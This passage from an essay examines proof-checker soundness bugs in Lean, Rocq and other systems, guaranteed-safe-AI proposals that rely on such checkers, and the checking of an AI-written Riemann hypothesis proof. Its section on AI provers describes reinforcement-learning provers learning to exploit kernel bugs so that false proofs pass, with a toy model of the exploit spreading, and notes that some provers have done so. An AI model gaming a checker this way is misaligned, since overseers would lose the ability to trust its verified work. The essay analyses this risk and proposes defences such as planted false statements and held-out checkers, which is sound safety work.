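Checkers also change from year to year. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) counts 12 Lean releases in 2025. Rechecking all of Mathlib with a new release is a good test on familiar proofs, but it can miss a bug introduced with a new feature, because the bug affects only proofs that use that feature.

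The most important assumption is that new inputs will resemble the old ones. Contributors to Mathlib mostly formalise theorems that mathematicians already believe, and they try to write valid proofs. Even a poor checker would have a good record on their work, for example one that accepts every valid proof and 1 in 100 purported proofs of false claims.

| Claims submitted | False claims among them | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False-result rate |
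|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from careful contributors | 100 | 1 | 99,900 | 1 in about 100,000 |
| 100,000, half of them false | 50,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 1 in about 100 |

The same checker has a false-result rate about a thousand times higher in the second row than in the first. If the people submitting the false claims know a proof of False that the checker accepts, it will accept all 50,000 false claims, and half of the accepted claims will be false.

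So the rule of three gives some information about the next theorem from a Mathlib contributor, but almost none about a proof built to get a false statement past the kernel. The kernel that accepted the Collatz disproof had also checked Mathlib, and checking Mathlib had not exposed the bug.

Adams raised this problem in the Schmalz thread. He thought heavy use had by then made errors in the kernels' rules unlikely. But he expected that if formal proof became a large business, companies would outsource it to contractors, and commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit soundness bugs. He compared colleagues who dismissed the risk to people in the 1970s and 1980s who saw no danger in computer security flaws.

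### Components where bugs recur

Bugs tend to appear in the same kinds of component across tools, even where the logic and the programming language differ.

| Component | Rocq | Lean | Isabelle and HOL systems | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast evaluation | two constructors with the same code | string slicing in compiled code | normalisation by evaluation | – |
| Definition checks | recursion through helper functions | nested inductive types | circular overloading | – |
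| Caches and stored state | a universe setting kept in two copies | equalities stored in groups | names that a proof could alter in HOL Light | a variable wrongly reused in CVC4 |
| Recent extensions | built-in arrays and floating-point numbers | the module system | – | finite fields in cvc5 |

Fast evaluation requires a second implementation of a calculation that the logic already defines, and the two must agree on every input. Agreement is hardest to ensure for the computer's native numbers and arrays, because of overflow, rounding and shared memory. Thirteen of the 56 entries in the Rocq list involve machine integers, floating-point numbers or arrays.

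Definitions are also difficult to check because no program can decide, for every set of definitions, whether it is safe. Developers therefore rely on an approximate test, and each time they extend it to accept more useful definitions, they can also let in an unsafe one.

A cache stores an earlier result to save time, and that result must still be right when it is reused. In Rocq, code in a tactic could alter the virtual machine's stored values for some variables. This bug lasted from version 8.1 to 8.16.1, about 16 years, probably because triggering it took an unusual combination of commands. A fuzzer or a reader can easily miss such a bug because each piece of code looks correct on its own and the error depends on what ran before.

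New features can also invalidate assumptions in older code. In September 2014 a change to Rocq allowed certain records (data types with named fields) to refer to themselves. The guard checker treated them as if they could not until Dénès repaired it in March 2016. Another bug arose between versions 8.4 and 8.5, when the developers merged two separately written features, background proof checking and definitions that work at any universe level. Together they could discard universe constraints, and the bug remained until version 8.10.

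## What do these failures mean when an AI writes the proof?

Kumar, Trail of Bits and most of the others who turned a soundness bug into a false theorem did it to expose the bug. An AI system that has to get its work past a checker may not have that goal. Yet some plans for controlling AI rely on checkers so that people can use an AI's work without trusting the AI.

### Ending the chain of overseers

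When people cannot judge an AI system's work, they can ask another AI system to judge it. But then they have to trust the second system or find a third to check it, and the chain has no obvious end. A proof checker could end it, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small program can therefore check proofs written by a far more capable system.

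Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want powerful AI systems to meet requirements that people have written, with proofs to show it, and they expect AI to find the proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a general form with three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
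- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* supplies a proof certificate that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

Suppose an AI writes a program to control a pump that fills a 100-litre tank.

1. According to the world model, the pump adds at most 5 litres a second and nothing else adds water.
2. The specification requires that the tank never hold more than 100 litres.
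3. The program reads the level every second and runs the pump for the next second only if the level is 95 litres or less.
4. The proof has two cases. If the pump runs, the level cannot pass 95 + 5 = 100 litres. If it doesn't run, the level doesn't rise.

A checker can confirm this without information about the AI that wrote the program. The framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

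Similar ideas are now common among people who use Lean. MIT lecture notes describe Lean's kernel as "the only component that must be trusted" and treat code from language models as untrusted search. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post by proof engineers, describes the hope that a check that can run on a laptop could protect people from an AI's mistakes "without you having to manually audit all outputs". De Moura told Superinteressante that when people write to the mathematician Terence Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check it in Lean first.

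The argument needs four premises:

1. The checker is simple enough for people to inspect.
2. It rarely accepts an invalid proof.
3. Its errors do not favour the AI that wrote the proof.
4. People can read and understand the statement that the AI proved.

### Is the checker simple, and does it rarely err?

HOL Light's core has fewer than 1,000 lines and is simple enough to inspect. AI companies mostly use Lean, whose kernel is more complicated, and nobody has written down all of Lean's type theory. The premise that proof checkers are simple is therefore true of some checkers but doubtful for Lean, the one that matters most at present.

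Lean's developers have responded by making it easier to run several kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel. Since version 4.35.0, a single command exports a proof and checks it with the official kernel and four others. One of the others, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of False if that set theory is consistent.

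Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner. People who trust con-leche for its correctness theorem are therefore already relying on an AI's work because a checker accepted it. That checker was Lean's official kernel, which had nine known bugs last summer. A kernel bug could in principle have let a false theorem about con-leche through. Checking the proof with nanoda as well would reduce the dependence on the official kernel.

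Assuming that errors are rare is safer when a proof's author is honest. Nobody has shown that a soundness bug spoiled a major result, and Mathlib's contributors have used Lean heavily for years. But that record does not justify what a team using AI provers on cryptographic code wrote in May 2026, that the Lean kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". This was not literally true. The kernel had the hash-collision bug from at least version 4.28.0 until August, so an AI that constructed the right input could have proved False.

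We can reasonably make the narrower claim that the kernel keeps an AI's ordinary mistakes, such as a misremembered lemma or a missing case, from becoming theorems. This protection is valuable to a team whose provers make many mistakes but aren't looking for kernel bugs.

### When the author searches for errors

A person's mistake in a proof will rarely coincide with a bug in the checker, because people don't choose their mistakes to get past it. A prover trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit such bugs, because it attempts many problems and the training reinforces whatever led to an accepted proof. Some provers have already learned to do this during training.

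A prover can learn this without any intention to deceive. Here is a simple model:

1. An honest attempt succeeds on three problems in ten. An attempt that uses a certain checker bug always succeeds.
2. At first, the prover stumbles on the bug in one attempt in 10,000.
3. After each round of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its success. The exploit therefore gains on honest attempts by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, in each round.
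4. After seven rounds the exploit makes up about 31% of attempts, and after eight rounds about 60%.

Real training is messier, but the model shows why a bug's rarity offers little protection. If the prover had found the bug only once in a million attempts, the exploit would need only four more rounds to become the usual method. The exploit spreads faster on difficult problems. If honest attempts succeed once in 100, an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 attempts accounts for half of them after two rounds. People most need a checker for problems they cannot solve themselves, which are also the problems where cheating has the greatest advantage.

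Developers can test for this by mixing in statements they know to be false. These have no valid proof, so one accepted proof reveals a bug. They can also keep one checker out of the training and use it only on the final results. The prover then gets no reward for exploiting bugs in that checker, although a proof that exploits a bug both checkers share would still get through.

A capable system could also look for bugs on purpose. Models found kernel bugs in both Rocq and Lean in 2026 when people asked them to, so they have the skill. People already do this when there is something to gain or a puzzle to solve. On the chat server where Skrivan and Morrison had discussed Lean's random-bytes function, Violeta Hernández recalled in December 2025 that when somebody proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, other users immediately thought of many ways to cheat it. She trusted Mathlib,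 but regretted that Lean could not offer the same guarantee in adversarial situations.

### Can people read what the AI proved?

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any result "checked in Lean". According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, they are whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

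Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies these questions to the 26 Lean files behind a personal website's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected them. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that the pages did not mention. This is a small sample from one site, but no kernel could have found the overstatements, because kernels don't check the English descriptions.

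People also misread Lean's output. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major problem because Lean accepted most of his proof and marked only a few errors in red. In a program, a few errors may mean the work is nearly done, and the programmer can often change what the program is supposed to do. A proof has a fixed goal, so one remaining error can contain the whole difficulty of the problem.

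### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Later that month came a much larger test of all four premises. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he made his discovery late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public.

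On 20 November he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no mathematical paper. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Nobody could read this one in a reasonable time, so people had to rely on the checkers to decide whether to believe it.

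The formal statement was the strongest part of the case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it more than a year earlier in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 as a precaution, because the zeta function has no value there but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

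On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered Buzzard's four questions in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, which declared "full confidence" in the proof on these grounds:

1. **The statement is right.** It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
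2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode both found that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people accepted the exported proof, where malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

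Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks himself, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. His log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), covers the main theorem and four others, including the same claim for the related Dirichlet L-functions. At 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement, it had these results:

| Check | Result | Detail |
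|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | passed | no errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | passed | only Lean's usual three |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | identical | 8,322 files |
| Official kernel, module by module | passed | no rejections |
| lean4lean, module by module | passed | five modules needed a higher step limit |
| nanoda on the export | accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
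| Latest con-leche on the export | accepted | just over three minutes on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison of the statements | matched | all five theorems |
| con-leche and con-ron as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | declined | one data type not supported |
| Official kernel on the export | still running | no verdict yet |
| Comparator from start to finish | still running | statements and axioms already passed |

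The two refusals came from versions that could not process one of the proof's data types, so they were not rejections. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof, but at that point the log showed no acceptance from con-ron. About sixteen hours later, the joint statement listed con-ron among the checkers that had checked the proof, presumably also in a newer version. Con-ron's check matters because con-ron is meant to guard against faults in the compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on.

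Known bugs are an unlikely explanation for the result. Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which included the August kernel repairs. That release still had the string-slicing bug behind the Fermat "proof", but exploiting it would have added an axiom to those the proof depends on, and Sutherland found only the usual three. According to Xataka, he told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was about zero.

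The checkers are less independent than Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests. It concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs, which is nearly right. But Lean4lean follows the official kernel's design, the official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and the checks on the export all depended on one export program. Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, and it helped Sutherland run the checks. Nobody has reported any sign that it exploited this position. Anyone who would rather not rely on Claude's checker can look at the official kernel and nanoda, which both accepted the proof.

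### What was still open in early December

Alpöge's note gave the length of the written argument as more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said that this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000. The joke did not affect the Lean code, which anyone could download and check.

Volunteers found that the final argument used only 6.6% of the code and that the rest built the tools for it, according to IT Home's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Their automatic trimming could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter, rewritten versions, one with about 300,000 lines and explanatory notes, the other with about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code. Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron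 accepted the result.

The short version is much easier to check. It compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. It also leaves less room for a hidden exploit, the worry Thomas raised in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. But it is only partly independent evidence, because Claude wrote both versions and started the second from the first. When it was released, no mathematician had read it from beginning to end.

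Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and his tools found no errors. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he is also using three AI systems to help him write an explanation for mathematicians. The second draft had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

Forshaw (2026) reported on 4 December in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

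Mathematicians and philosophers mostly argued about understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so they don't count the AI's Riemann argument as one. Tao complained that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it (quoted in The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand (news report quoted in Off the Kuff, *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

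These objections do not show that the theorem is false. In the same report, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said on the first day, while others were still checking the code, that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. The referees of Hales's Kepler proof needed years to reach 99%. Maynard also warned that one has to be careful that a Lean verification proves what one wants it to prove.

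Alessandro Masullo released a separate, unfinished proof on the same day. He wrote its roughly 900 pages without AI. If it holds up, it will confirm the theorem but not Claude's argument. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and a checker with a soundness bug can accept an invalid proof of a true statement, as Lean did with Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Wrong specifications and wrong models of the world

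The premise that people can read the statement was unusually easy to satisfy for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is short, experts had agreed on its wording in advance, and it is about numbers, so it needs no model of the physical world. Critics of guaranteed safe AI think that requirements for an AI system will be much harder to state and that wrong specifications and world models are a greater danger than kernel bugs.

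Andrew Dickson made this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to a physical system only as far as the model matches that system. He doubts that anyone can model or measure something like a human body well enough to prove that an AI's actions will not harm it. In the water tank example, if the model leaves out rain that can fall into the tank, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid and every kernel will accept it.

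The record of verified software supports the critics. Most of the bugs that Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in specifications or unverified code, and the wrong rounding constant that Symbolic Software found in libcrux was in a specification. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project with Nethermind to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. After a bug in SP1 Hypercube, Gunton explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) that the project had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, which is probably less than someone who had read only the announcement would have expected.

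Supporters of formal methods can reply that many useful specifications are narrow. A team at Google DeepMind had AI agents prove that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal meets its specification, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean for the protocol and the compiled code, and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. If that means 1% of those lines, people would have to read 65,000 lines, which is a lot but possible. The agents also wrote the definitions of what each processor instruction does, which make up part of the world model. Engineers can test such definitions by running the same instructions on a real processor, but nobody can run a comparable test on a model of how a society will respond to an AI system.

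Sometimes an existing program or text can serve as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI models translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved that the translations were faithful. The models did 97% on their own, and people solved six of the hardest by hand before the models finished the rest. The company concludes that verified software can grow "without marginal human oversight". This is plausible for translation, because software can generate the specification from the original. A new program has no original, so somebody still has to decide what it should do.

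Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues do not require a perfect world model either. A cautious model can allow for more than the designers expect, such as up to 2 litres of rain a second falling into the tank. Then no program for the pump can meet the specification, because the level may rise even when the pump is off. The designers learn from the failed proof that the tank needs a drain. This works only if someone thinks to include rain in the model.

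The critics are right about honest authors, whose proofs rarely trigger a kernel bug but often rest on a wrong assumption. Both dangers grow when an AI searches for anything a checker will accept. A vague specification is probably easier to exploit than a kernel, and checking the proof with more kernels won't fix it, especially if the AI also wrote the specification. Kernel bugs still matter when people write the specification carefully, because an AI that can prove False can prove that its work meets any specification.
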